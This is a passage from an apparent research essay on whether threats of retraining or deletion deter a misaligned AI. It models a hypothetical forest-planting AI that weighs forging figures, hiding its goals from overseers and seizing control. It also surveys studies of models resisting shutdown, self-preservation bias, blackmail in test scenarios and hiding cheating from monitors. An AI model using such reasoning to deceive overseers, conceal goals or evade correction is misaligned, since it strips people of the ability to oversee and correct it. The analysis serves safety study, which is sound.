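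A person's tastes, habits and patterns of attention are part of both their goals and their skills, so it is hard to train the skills without affecting the values. The engine picture overlooks this because it assumes that goals and skills are separate parts. Carlsmith makes the same point with an animal rights activist who is attached to a similar machine and works for decades on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. The activist would probably become less soft-hearted towards the animals nearby, whatever happened to the donations.

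Carlsmith describes another difficulty, which he credits to Katja Grace. If almost any far-reaching goal would lead an AI to behave well in training, then training doesn't favor the particular goal the AI started with. An AI could drift from wanting paperclips to wanting staples without any change in its score.

A looser version of the hypothesis allows some drift, so it depends on how much the AI would accept. The changes might not matter to it, just as people seldom mind the small shifts in their values that come from reading books or making friends. Or they might matter but preserve most of what the AI originally valued. Carlsmith's example is a paperclip maximiser that becomes a *blue* paperclip maximiser. It now wastes money on paint, but its old self would still much rather see it succeed than most other agents. Similarly, a forest AI might come out of training caring only about oak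 forest. If oak is slower and more expensive to plant, the future might score 85 by the old goal instead of 100.

Carlsmith could not say how large the changes would be. An altruist who emerged obsessed with bricks would have gained nothing from the deal, whereas a hardened activist might still donate. Carlsmith also notes a tension with the common worry that small differences between goals can become enormous when a very powerful system pursues them. Suppose training shifts the forest AI's goal from forest to tree cover. A planner with modest abilities would plant much the same woods as before, but a far more capable one might cover the country in rows of identical eucalyptus, which may hardly count as forest under the old goal.

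### Changes nobody meant to make

Carlsmith had to argue largely from analogies, but researchers have since measured some of the effects of further training, many of which are unintended. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built an automated search for training data that looks ordinary but changes a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. Until then researchers knew of only a few dozen examples, such as the 2025 discovery that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in conversations that weren't about code.

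Each dataset has about 150 questions and answers. The search trained a small Qwen model on one candidate dataset after another and tested whether the model had become more likely to do one of eight things, including threatening the user, talking as if it lived in the nineteenth century and resisting shutdown. The search produced 6,575 datasets that passed the final checks. One of them contains advice on vegan dinner menus and quiet places to visit in Japan, and training on it made the model resist shutdown more often.

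Most of the effects carry over from one small model to others. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on the same data, 72 per cent of the datasets raised the same behaviour in all five. People are poor at predicting the effects. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read samples of the data and correctly named a behaviour it induced in 63 per cent of their attempts, when guessing would have been right half the time. A leading language model was right 86 per cent of the time.

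The effects are often small, however. After the training on dinner menus and travel tips, only 6 of 80 test answers showed any resistance to shutdown. Some effects also did not recur when Ye and colleagues trained on the same datasets again. And because they were searching for odd cases, the agency cannot use their results to estimate how often ordinary retraining goes wrong. They do cite an example from commercial practice, in which Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills had made it less honest.

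Retraining can also have good side effects. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual training with conversations about health in which the model was rewarded for good conduct. They compared it with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The first model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. On one set of impossible coding tasks, it scored 0.400 for not cheating, while the other model scored 0.136.

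If an agency retrained its AI just to make it report seedling figures honestly, the retraining might therefore also change how the AI treats landowners. This makes it hard for the AI to estimate how much it stands to lose from even a narrow-sounding retraining.

### How far the intended change goes

How far training moves a model's values seems to depend heavily on the method and the data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through training, asking them 550 questions on 11 contested topics. Another model classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

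Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Training on real chatbot conversations raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. The preference training that followed, on widely used data, usually did much less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, though one method still raised support by 27 points on climate change. They suggest that the better and worse answers in such data differ mainly in style, so they give the model little guidance about values.

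The researchers then wrote 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training on these pairs with PPO still moved support for immigration by no more than 2 points either way, as expected, since PPO penalises distance from the starting model. DPO raised support by 53 points when the data favoured the side the model already leaned towards, but moved it only part of the way towards the other side when the data favoured that side. Opinions on immigration are not final goals, but the result suggests that strengthening a leaning can be easier than reversing it.

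Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a motive that was far easier to overturn. They first trained a large model on documents about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later favoured different choices, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. But when 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2 per cent) favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13 per cent. The same share of contrary examples cut a profit-seeking model's preference for profit from 92 to 46 per cent.

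In conversation, however, the two charter-trained models were hard to tell apart. Both could recite the charter, and both endorsed it about equally often. So a model can keep professing a goal that no longer influences its choices much, and an agency that judged its retraining by interviewing the AI could easily be wrong about what the retraining had done.

The opposite mistake is to assume that retraining has removed the cause of a behaviour because the behaviour has stopped. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from taking unethical actions, such as blackmail, in fictional test scenarios. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate of such actions only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding careful ethical reasoning to the answers reduced it to about 3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had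 trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

For the agency, that would be an AI that reports every seedling correctly but inflates the number of jobs its projects create. Such an AI would have lost little by its old standard.

### How long the change lasts

Developers keep training their models, often for reasons unrelated to goals, and this later training may remove a goal that survived retraining or the goal that replaced it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports on two Qwen models that had been trained to behave better in scenarios like Anthropic's. After further harmless training, their misconduct rose back towards its original level, while their scores on science questions recovered. The experiment used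 a single training run for each model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar case, in which the effects of earlier training faded. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about badly behaved AIs. Both copies then went through the usual training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. They still differed on questions close to the content of the documents, but when they carried out tasks, neither differed significantly from a copy that had read no such documents.

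One explanation is that models tend to revert towards what they learned earliest, from the enormous body of text they start with. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence for this tendency, which researchers call alignment elasticity. It would not necessarily help the forest AI keep its goal. If the agency had added the wish for forests late in training, a model that lost its new interest in vans might lose its interest in forests too, and revert to whatever it was like before.

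Other traits have proved durable. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that a trait could last through at least 20 rounds of fine-tuning without growing stronger, provided there was plenty of data to instill and maintain it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements from teaching Claude its principles persisted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not work against them.

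Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model keeps the rules it has been taught when later training rewards it for breaking one. They taught an open-weight OpenAI model five rules, two of which were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America. Then they rewarded it for breaking the rule against helping with serious harm whenever a request took a particular form. Halfway through this training, the model gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of such requests, compared with 82 per cent for the original model given the same rewards. By the end, the two models hardly differed.

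Of the other rules, the preference for America often wore away, even when the researchers kept rewarding the rules, but the cheese preference mostly survived. When Khursheed and colleagues instead rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the model learned to cheat on them, but it still cheated only about half as often as the original model on unrelated written tasks. Training seems to have removed the traits that conflicted with the reward and left many of the others, with no obvious pattern in which of the others it removed.

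Results may vary so widely partly because some systems keep relearning from earlier experience during retraining. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reports this effect in much simpler agents, small networks that learned to follow a rule of conduct and then trained in a setting that favoured breaking it. Networks that kept relearning from their earlier experience almost always kept following the rule, while those that learned only from the new setting ended up breaking it every time. If the agency's training mix still contained old forestry work, for instance to preserve the AI's knowledge of land, more of the old goal might survive.

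### The size of an unreliable threat

None of these experiments tested a highly capable AI with a single, settled final goal, but they make it hard to believe that retraining would replace such a goal as neatly as the earlier calculations assumed. The forest AI has to account for this when it estimates what it could lose.

Take the threat to retrain it to schedule vans, which would cost 80 points if it worked. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that most of its wish for forests would survive, so that it would lose only 5 points. Its expected loss is then

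0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 5 = 57.5 points.

If the AI still loses the full 80 when it is deleted without a successor, deletion is now clearly a larger threat than retraining, although the two were equal when retraining was certain to work.

Unreliability has the opposite effect on a mild threat. If the agency means only to add a wish for honest accounts, the AI might expect to lose 5 points. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the training will accidentally wreck its interest in forests, a loss of 80 points, the expected loss rises to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 80, or 12.5 points. Unreliable training therefore makes drastic retraining less frightening and gentle correction more frightening, which is awkward for an agency that wants its AI to fear the first and accept the second.

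The forest AI cares only about the average amount of forest, so not knowing what training would turn it into is not a loss in itself. A habit of apologising too much wouldn't matter either, unless it put landowners off.

That average can decide whether the threat works at all. In the original example, the agency had an even chance of catching a forgery, so forging was worthwhile unless the AI expected fewer than 500 hectares after getting caught. Suppose successful retraining would leave 200 hectares and failed retraining 1,000, because the AI would carry on planting. If *t* is the chance of success, the threat works only when

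200*t* + 1,000(1 − *t*) < 500,

which means that *t* must be above 62.5 per cent. It is the AI's own estimate of *t* that counts here. An AI that knew how 164 examples had overturned the charter might put it high. One that expected the agency to stop as soon as it gave the right answers in an interview would put it much lower.

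## An experiment on which changes language models reject

The forest AI is invented, but researchers can ask real language models which changes they would accept. Hao and Ho, whose figures on substitutes appear earlier, also asked models to approve or reject the deletion of their weights and, separately, the replacement of their goal. A model that cared only about its goal should accept new weights that preserve that goal and object to a new goal.

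### How the models learned what they were

Hao and Ho took one model from each of the gpt-oss, Muse, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma series. They trained five versions of each model, each with a different answer to what "I" refers to. The answers were the model's weights, the process now running, its model family (the past and future versions in its series), its goal, and its stable preferences.

Each version trained on 1,200 short dialogues. Hao and Ho wrote 100 questions about what the model is, what would count as the same model, what it could survive and when it would end. One language model paraphrased each question eleven times, and another wrote answers based on a fixed definition. The answers were also checked for any implied desire, intention or value judgment.

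Afterwards, each model played an AI that checks records for a working service. An operator proposed a change, said that both the old and the new arrangement met the team's requirements, and left the decision to the model. In the weights scenario, new weights replace the old ones and the operator deletes every copy of the old ones, while the objective, preferences and memories stay the same. In the goal scenario, the operator replaces the model's "standing objective" with a different one and changes nothing else. Other scenarios restart the running process, retire the rest of the model family or replace the preferences. Each model answered each question 64 times, and another language model classified the answers.

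Neither scenario quite matches a penalty that the conservation agency might announce. The weights scenario is a deletion, but with a successor that has the same goal. The goal scenario is more like giving a model new standing instructions than retraining it, because the weights don't change. But as with retraining, a capable system stops pursuing the old goal, and that is what matters to the forest AI.

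### What the untrained models rejected

On average, the original models rejected the deletion of their weights in 53 per cent of their decisions and the replacement of their goal in 69 per cent, but the models differed a lot from one another.

| Original model | Rejected deleting its weights | Rejected replacing its goal |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 56% | 89% |
| Muse | 47% | 97% |
| Qwen | 64% | 31% |
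| DeepSeek | 62% | 55% |
| Gemma | 38% | 72% |

The figures for gpt-oss are weak evidence, because it reached a decision in only 9 of its 64 answers to each question. Of the other four models, Muse and Gemma objected more to a new goal, while Qwen and DeepSeek objected more to losing their weights. These results don't justify concluding that language models in general object more to one than the other.

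Even Muse may not have been protecting its goal. The operator gives no reason for the change, and a careful employee might refuse to change a working system's purpose without being told why. The original models rejected the replacement of their preferences even more often, in 97 per cent of their decisions.

The models agreed more in another scenario, in which the operator sets up a second deployment and lets the model choose three of six things to carry over from the first. The original models included their objectives in 93 per cent of answers and their exact weights in 28 per cent, and all five included their objectives more often than their weights. The first deployment keeps running unchanged, so the model loses nothing by leaving an item out. It may have chosen its objectives because it assumed that a second record checker should do the same job as the first.

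### What the training changed

Hao and Ho report that the models became more likely to reject whichever operation would end what they had learned to call "I". The reported increases are 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the model family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences. Hao and Ho describe these as increases over the original models, but their detailed results don't support that. The figures fit much better as the gap between models that had learned to identify with a given thing and models that had learned one of the other four answers.

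| What the operation ends | Original models rejected it | Models that identified with it | Average of the other four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Compared with the original models, rejection rose by about 18 points for weights, 32 for the running process and 43 for the model family. It did not change for the goal, and it fell by 6 points for preferences.

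The choice of comparison matters because the training often made models less likely to reject losing things they had not learned to identify with. For example, the versions that identified with their model family rejected the deletion of their weights only 5 per cent of the time. A model can therefore look protective of its goal compared with the other trained versions, even if it is no more protective than it was before training.

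The models that identified with their goal rejected the deletion of their weights in 11 per cent of their decisions and the replacement of their goal in 69 per cent, which is roughly how the forest AI would answer. But almost all of this contrast comes from the models rejecting deletion less often after the training, since they had rejected a new goal just as often before it. Without gpt-oss, though, whose original version rarely made a decision, the rate of rejecting a new goal rose with the training from 64 to 79 per cent.

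Models in two of the other versions rejected a new goal even more often. Those that identified with the running process did so in 85 per cent of their decisions, and those that identified with their preferences did so in 76 per cent. The models that identified with the running process objected to most changes, so they may have become generally cautious. A model evidently doesn't need to think that it *is* its goal to object to a new one.

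### Deletion with and without the old goal

The new weights in the weights scenario pursue the old goal, so the answers can't show what a model thinks of being deleted along with its goal. The substitution scenarios come closer to testing this, because the operator deletes the model's weights and gives its work to another system.

The models that identified with their goal almost always approved an identical substitute, but they approved an unrelated one, which had a different objective, only about half the time. All five approved the identical substitute more often, by 17 to 67 percentage points, whereas the original models had no common pattern. The original Muse approved the identical substitute 16 per cent of the time and the unrelated one 93 per cent of the time, and the original Gemma always approved both.

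Models that identified with their preferences were also selective about their substitutes. They approved an identical substitute in 84 per cent of their decisions and an unrelated one in only 13 per cent, a larger gap than for the goal.

The unrelated substitute and the goal scenario both end with a system that pursues some other objective, but only the goal scenario keeps the old weights. The forest AI would rank the two by how much forest each system would lead to, regardless of whose weights were running. The goal-identified models rejected the unrelated substitute 48 per cent of the time and the new goal 69 per cent, and four of the five objected more to the new goal.

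Taken at face value, the results suggest that these models prefer being deleted to being kept running for a different purpose. I would not put much weight on this. The goal scenario came with instructions about working in a production service, while the substitution scenario came with only a general instruction to be helpful, and that difference alone might explain the gap. Neither scenario specifies the new objective, and the forest AI could not answer without knowing whether the new system would schedule vans or clear land.

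### Being a goal and wanting an outcome

Unlike the forest AI, the goal-identified models may have approved an identical substitute because they expected to survive as that substitute. Some evidence supports this. When Hao and Ho asked whether an identical system running elsewhere was the same individual as them, the original models almost never said it was, while the goal-identified models said so in 80 per cent of their decisions.

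The difference from the forest AI is clearer in a scenario about copying. An operator proposes to run a full copy of the model where another system already does the required work. The copy would not advance the objective, so an AI that cared only about the objective would have no reason to want it. Yet the goal-identified models approved copying themselves in 43 per cent of answers and copying an unrelated system in 16 per cent. For the original models, the figures were 15 and 0 per cent. The results again varied widely between models, from 3 per cent approval of a self-copy for Gemma to 78 per cent for gpt-oss.

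In another scenario, the model is about to be retired with no backup and chooses how to configure its successor. The goal-identified models gave the successor their own objective in 98 per cent of their choices, as the forest AI would. But in 67 per cent they also chose to train it to think of itself as its objective. The successor's objective was already fixed for as long as it would be in use, so this training could hardly have protected that objective. The choice looks more like an attempt to pass on a self-image than to get records checked.

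None of these scenarios measures how hard a model would work for its objective or what it would give up to achieve it. A person can sincerely say that teaching is who they are and still be a lazy teacher. To find out whether a model wants an outcome, researchers would have to vary the outcome while keeping what happens to the model the same, for instance by telling it that an unrelated system would check the records better than it could.

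### Choices without consequences

Hao and Ho trained each version once, with a single random seed, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between runs. A gap of 8 points for the goal could easily be due to chance. They also used a small set of dialogues with much the same form, and did not test whether the new self-conceptions would survive further training.

A more basic limit is that the models' answers had no consequences. The models had no tools and no access to their own weights, and the operator existed only in the text. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, argue that what models say they would choose may differ from what they choose when they face the consequences, as it does for people. They therefore had 20 models carry out the tasks the models picked. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was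 tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. Testing deletion this way would be much harder, because the model would have to believe the threat, and a researcher who carried it out could no longer test the model.

Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 about a real event, its own upcoming retirement, and the model expressed generally neutral sentiments. But Anthropic was keeping the weights, so the model was not facing deletion.

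Another approach is to look for inconsistency instead of asking models what they want. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) had each model compare an old system with a slightly better new one, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. If a model argued for keeping the old system when it played the old one, but for replacing it when it played the new one, the role had changed its judgment.

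One Qwen model contradicted itself in this way in 76.6 per cent of cases. The rate fell to 67.9 per cent when Migliarini and colleagues added that the new system was a fine-tuned version of the old one. In a version of the model that reasons at length before answering, the rate fell from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent, but that version's results varied so much between runs that the drop may be partly chance.

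This resembles the finding that models with certain self-conceptions prefer a substitute like themselves, though here nobody had trained the model to adopt a self-conception. But a fine-tuned version could have the same goal or a different one, and the added sentence doesn't specify which. Hearing that its replacement was a fine-tuned version of itself would not reassure the forest AI, since that is what retraining would produce. Researchers have also reported models resisting training that conflicts with their values, although Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) caution in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that the scenarios were artificial and that the models may have been playing a role.

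## When the threat of retraining deters

An AI that would lose 85 points by being retrained to build holiday homes may still forge the seedling figures. It may not have heard of the threat, may doubt that the agency would carry it out, or may expect to get away with the forgery. It may also expect the agency to retrain it eventually however it behaves, in which case honesty would not prevent the loss. The simple condition for a sanction given at the start obscured this last possibility because it treated the value of good behaviour as a fixed number.

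### The chance of retraining anyway

As in the comparison with deletion, *K* and *R* are what the future is worth to the AI if the agency keeps it unchanged or retrains it. Let *r* be the chance that the agency retrains the AI even though it has behaved well. Good behaviour is then worth

(1 − *r*)*K* + *rR*.

Misbehaviour succeeds with probability *s*, and success is worth *W*, counting everything that follows from it. If it fails, the agency retrains the AI with probability *q* and otherwise lets it carry on as before. Misbehaviour is then worth

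*sW* + (1 − *s*)[(1 − *q*)*K* + *qR*].

The AI behaves well if it values the expected result more than that of misbehaving. All three probabilities are the AI's own estimates, so even a threat the agency intends to carry out won't deter the AI if the AI doesn't believe it.

Let *K* be 100, *R* 15 and *W* 150, which fits the forgery that would win half as much forest again. Suppose the agency has improved its checks, so that a forgery succeeds only one time in ten, and that it retrains the AI after nine out of ten failures. A failed forgery then leaves forests with 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 15, or 23.5 points on average, and forging is worth

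0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 23.5 = 36.15.

Honesty is worth 100 − 85*r*. If the AI is sure that the agency will leave an honest planner alone, *r* is 0 and honesty is worth 100, so forging is a bad idea. Honesty is still the better choice when *r* is 0.5, where it is worth 57.5. When *r* is 0.9, honesty is worth only 23.5 and the AI does better by forging. The two options are equal when *r* is about 0.75.

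If the agency deletes AIs instead of retraining them, 20 replaces 15 throughout and the limit on *r* falls from 0.751 to 0.748. If it deletes forgers but still retrains honest AIs for its own reasons, the limit is 0.70. The choice between the two penalties therefore makes little difference to whether the threat works.

Rearranging the comparison shows why. The AI behaves when

*r* < (1 − *s*)*q* − *s*(*W* − *K*)/(*K* − *R*).

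The product (1 − *s*)*q* is the chance that the agency retrains a forger, here 0.81. The fraction, about 0.06 here, compares what the AI hopes to gain by forging with what it would lose by being retrained. A harsher penalty can only shrink the fraction, so even an unlimited penalty would not raise the limit above 0.81. The table changes one number at a time.

| What changes | The threat deters while *r* is below |
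|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| The new goal is to prevent forests (*R* = 0) | 0.76 |
| The agency retrains the AI after only half of failed forgeries (*q* = 0.5) | 0.39 |
| Forgeries succeed three times in ten (*s* = 0.3) | 0.45 |
| A successful forgery is worth far more (*W* = 500) | 0.34 |

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) summarises a similar finding from criminology, that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment does.

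Severity matters when the loss is small. The AI might lose only 5 points from retraining that just added a wish for honest accounts. The fraction would then be 1, and the AI would forge even if honesty guaranteed that nobody would retrain it. Unreliable retraining weakens the threat less. If failed attempts reduced the AI's expected loss from 85 points to 57.5, the limit on *r* would still be 0.72.

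### Knowing about the threat and believing it

A language model might learn of a threat from its instructions or from documents in its training data. If the agency posted a notice on its website after training had finished, the notice would have no effect unless the model read it.

The threat is harder to believe, because the AI has to predict what the agency would actually do after catching it. The credibility condition in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* implies that a misaligned AI can safely do harm that is small or that people would lose a lot by punishing. Forged seedling figures may well qualify, since the agency would have to give up its best forest planner over a forgery that would have brought in more forest if it had worked. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) similarly points out that terminating an AI agent in high-stakes work can cause large economic losses.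 An AI that knows it is hard to replace may reasonably put *q* at 0.5 instead of 0.9.

The threat is more credible if the agency would welcome an excuse to retrain the AI. But the agency may then retrain it without one, so whatever raises *q* tends to raise *r* as well, and the threat deters only if there is a gap between them.

The gap exists when misconduct tells the agency something it didn't know. Suppose the agency would retrain any planner that it believed cared only about forests. If it has no other way of finding out, a forgery is strong evidence and an honest record is mildly reassuring, so *q* is high and *r* is low. Now suppose the agency could read an AI's goals directly from its weights. A forgery would tell it nothing new, *q* would equal *r*, and the threat would have no effect. (The agency would hardly need a threat by then.)

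### Salib and Goldstein's argument that threats add nothing

Salib and Goldstein think that a capable misaligned AI should expect people to try to shut it down or retrain it no matter what it does. They model people and AIs as two players that can each attack or ignore the other. An attack on the AI is anything that keeps it from pursuing its goals, including shutdown and retraining. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first.

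| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better either way, and people face the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

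Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. Salib and Goldstein derive this order by assuming that a successful attacker takes over resources the loser would have used, that attacks destroy some of what there is to win, that striking is better than being struck, and that two attacks destroy more than one. They acknowledge that other games might fit, such as an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace if it expects the other to keep it. They focus on the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

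As described earlier, the company that owns an AI has a motive to attack it because a replacement that shared more of the company's goals would be worth more. Salib and Goldstein add that an AI has no free time in which it could harmlessly pursue its own goals. The company owns all of the AI's working hours and everything it earns, so the company loses out whenever the AI diverts effort. The company also keeps the benefit of shutting the AI down, while much of the risk of retaliation falls on other people, so it may act when everyone else would prefer it to wait.

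Salib and Goldstein conclude that threatening such an AI with penalties "adds no marginal disincentive". They cite the economist George Stigler, who argued that capital punishment leaves no room for marginal deterrence, because someone who already faces execution for a minor assault has no further penalty to fear for murder.

Salib and Goldstein make a stronger claim than Stigler, whose criminal could avoid punishment by committing no crime. Their AI faces the maximum penalty even if it has done nothing, so *r* is 1 in the model. Honesty is then worth 15, while forging is worth at least 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 15, or 28.5, even if the agency retrains every forger it catches. Forging is the better choice as long as it has any chance of success.

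However, this conclusion holds only if the retraining that an honest AI expects is as bad as the penalty, as well as certain. Suppose the agency is certain to retrain its planner eventually, but only to add a wish for honest accounts, which leaves the future worth 95. The agency can still threaten to turn forgers into builders of holiday homes. Honesty is then worth 95 and forging about 36, so the threat deters forging even though *r* is 1.

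Salib and Goldstein's model leaves out cases like this because it treats shutdown, retraining and total control as a single move. Their reason is that a limited attack leaves the other side able to strike back, so each side should aim to disempower the other permanently. This is plausible for two rivals of similar strength, but less so for an owner adjusting a system it can switch off at any time.

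They also write that AIs cannot be made worse off than they already expect to be. Strictly speaking, the forest AI could be. Suppose an honest AI is sure to end up building holiday homes, worth 15 points, and the agency threatens forgers with an outcome even worse for forests, worth *X* points. Forging is then worth 15 + 0.9*X*, so the threat deters only if *X* is below zero. The conservation agency would have to threaten to destroy existing forest, and the AI would have no reason to believe the threat.

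### How close *r* is to one

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power. They exclude systems that people can reliably control, which they think include today's, and systems too strong for anyone to stop. The model roughly illustrates why these limits matter. If a forgery has only a 1 per cent chance of success, the threat deters as long as *r* is below 0.89. If the chance is more than about 60 per cent, the threat fails even when *r* is zero, because the AI would attempt the forgery even though it had nothing to fear from being honest.

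In the middle range, much depends on what the owner knows. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent will seem unsatisfactory only if the owner knows the figure. The owner also needs something better to replace it with, and the money to do so. Suppose the agency has an even chance of discovering what its planner really wants, and a 60 per cent chance of then being able to afford to retrain it. Multiplying these gives an *r* of only 0.3.

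However, almost every model should expect its developer to replace it eventually. A planner that shares most of the agency's goals loses little when it is replaced, because its successor will probably plant forests too. A planner with very different goals can expect the agency to remove those goals as soon as it notices them, so the threat of retraining is weakest against the AIs that most need deterring.

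Small risks also add up. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that its owners may shut down at any step with a fixed probability *h*. The AI earns one unit of reward for each step it runs, and it counts each step *γ* times as much as the one before. If it cooperates, it can expect a total of

1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *h*)).

With *γ* at 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk per step, this is about 50 units, compared with 100 for an AI that is never shut down. Losing half of the future is like having an *r* of 0.5, and the agency's threat could still work at that level. If the AI is more patient, with *γ* at 0.999, it can expect 91 units out of a possible 1,000. Losing about 91 per cent of the future is like having an *r* of 0.91, and the threat fails.

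Saklakov concludes that a risk of just 1 per cent per step gives a far-sighted AI a strong incentive to seize control. The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, though the AI loses something in the process, so it overstates the temptation for an AI that would probably fail. In the model, people who realise that the AI has this incentive have a reason to shut it down first. That makes shutdown more likely, so the AI has even less to lose by seizing control.

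How long a step lasts makes a large difference. If the risk is 1 per cent a year and the forest AI cares about a ten-year planting programme, the chance that it will be retrained before the programme ends is under 10 per cent. If it cares about forests over a century, the chance is 63 per cent.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, before the model had reached any users, and gave up a planned product launch to do so. This is some evidence of what developers do when they find a problem. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the standard is extremely high for models the company ships to users.

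An AI that learned of this case should put *r* well above zero for a model that tests badly. But OpenAI was responding to the model's behaviour in tests, and would presumably have kept to its planned October release if the model had stayed within its authority. In Salib and Goldstein's picture, by contrast, good behaviour makes no difference. The case also does not help distinguish a model that behaves well generally from one that behaves well only in tests.

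One model's misconduct can also raise the standard for others. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got onto the public internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and made its alignment training and thresholds stricter. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer. A later model that had no part in the break-in may therefore fail a test it would have passed before, so its *r* has gone up.

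### Correction, punishment and concealment

Developers usually retrain a system to correct goals they have found to be wrong, even if the system has done no harm, just as a car maker recalls cars with faulty brakes whether or not they have crashed. Punishment, by contrast, responds to an act, so an agent can avoid it by not committing the act.

An AI can avoid correction only by giving up the goal or hiding it. A person threatened with punishment for their opinions might change their mind and later be glad they did. For the forest AI, changing its goal is the loss it wants to avoid, so its only remaining option is to hide the goal.

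Suppose the agency has an 80 per cent chance of retraining a planner that openly cares only about forests, and a 20 per cent chance of retraining one that hides this. Honest work is then worth 32 to the open planner and 83 to the secretive one. If the other numbers stay the same, forging is worth about 36 to either. The open planner does better by forging, because it will probably be retrained anyway and has little to lose. The secretive planner does better by working honestly.

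So the threat of retraining deters forgery by an AI that has deceived the agency about its goals, but not by one that has been candid. This is bad for the agency even if it never sees another forged figure, because its planner will behave well only while it lacks a better chance of success, and the agency won't know this.

Even an AI with good goals might hide a trait that would lead people to stop it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives the example of people who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. An aligned AI that expected this would also conceal its abilities if it valued continuing to run. The forest AI would do the same if it thought forests would suffer without it.

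Correction can work on an AI that doesn't know about it, which is an advantage over punishment. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* also models a population of AIs in which developers copy and modify some systems and retire others. Monitors detect misaligned variants with a certain probability and take away a fraction of their resources. If the probability multiplied by the fraction is high enough, the misaligned variants die out, whatever they believe about the monitors. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads, and beyond a tipping point the misaligned variants take over.

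Training can also favour concealment without any AI planning to hide. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies theories of human crime to recent AI incidents, found no case of classical deterrence, where offenders hold back because they expect a sanction. It did find parallels to restrictive deterrence, where offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend. In one such parallel, Anthropic found that grading had "substantially damaged" people's ability to monitor a line of models through their written reasoning. In experiments elsewhere, models under similar pressure learned to hide their cheating from monitors that read their reasoning.

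These models may never have anticipated anything. Training that penalises visible signs of misconduct favours any behaviour that doesn't show them, including both honest work and well-hidden cheating. *Deviant Machines* therefore recommends that developers keep the signals they penalise separate from the ones they use for monitoring. The conservation agency could follow this advice by retraining its AI for forging figures but never for what it admits in an interview. The agency would have to hear some unwelcome things and still leave the AI's goals alone, at least for a while. Whether an AI would trust a promise to do so is a separate problem.

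### What models do when they expect an audit

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether real models respond to the chance of being caught. It used a fictional scenario in which an AI working for a company faces deactivation and can blackmail the person responsible. The model's instructions put the probability of an audit at 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95 per cent. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points across three models. The models also discussed the probability more in their written reasoning, which suggests that the number itself had some influence.

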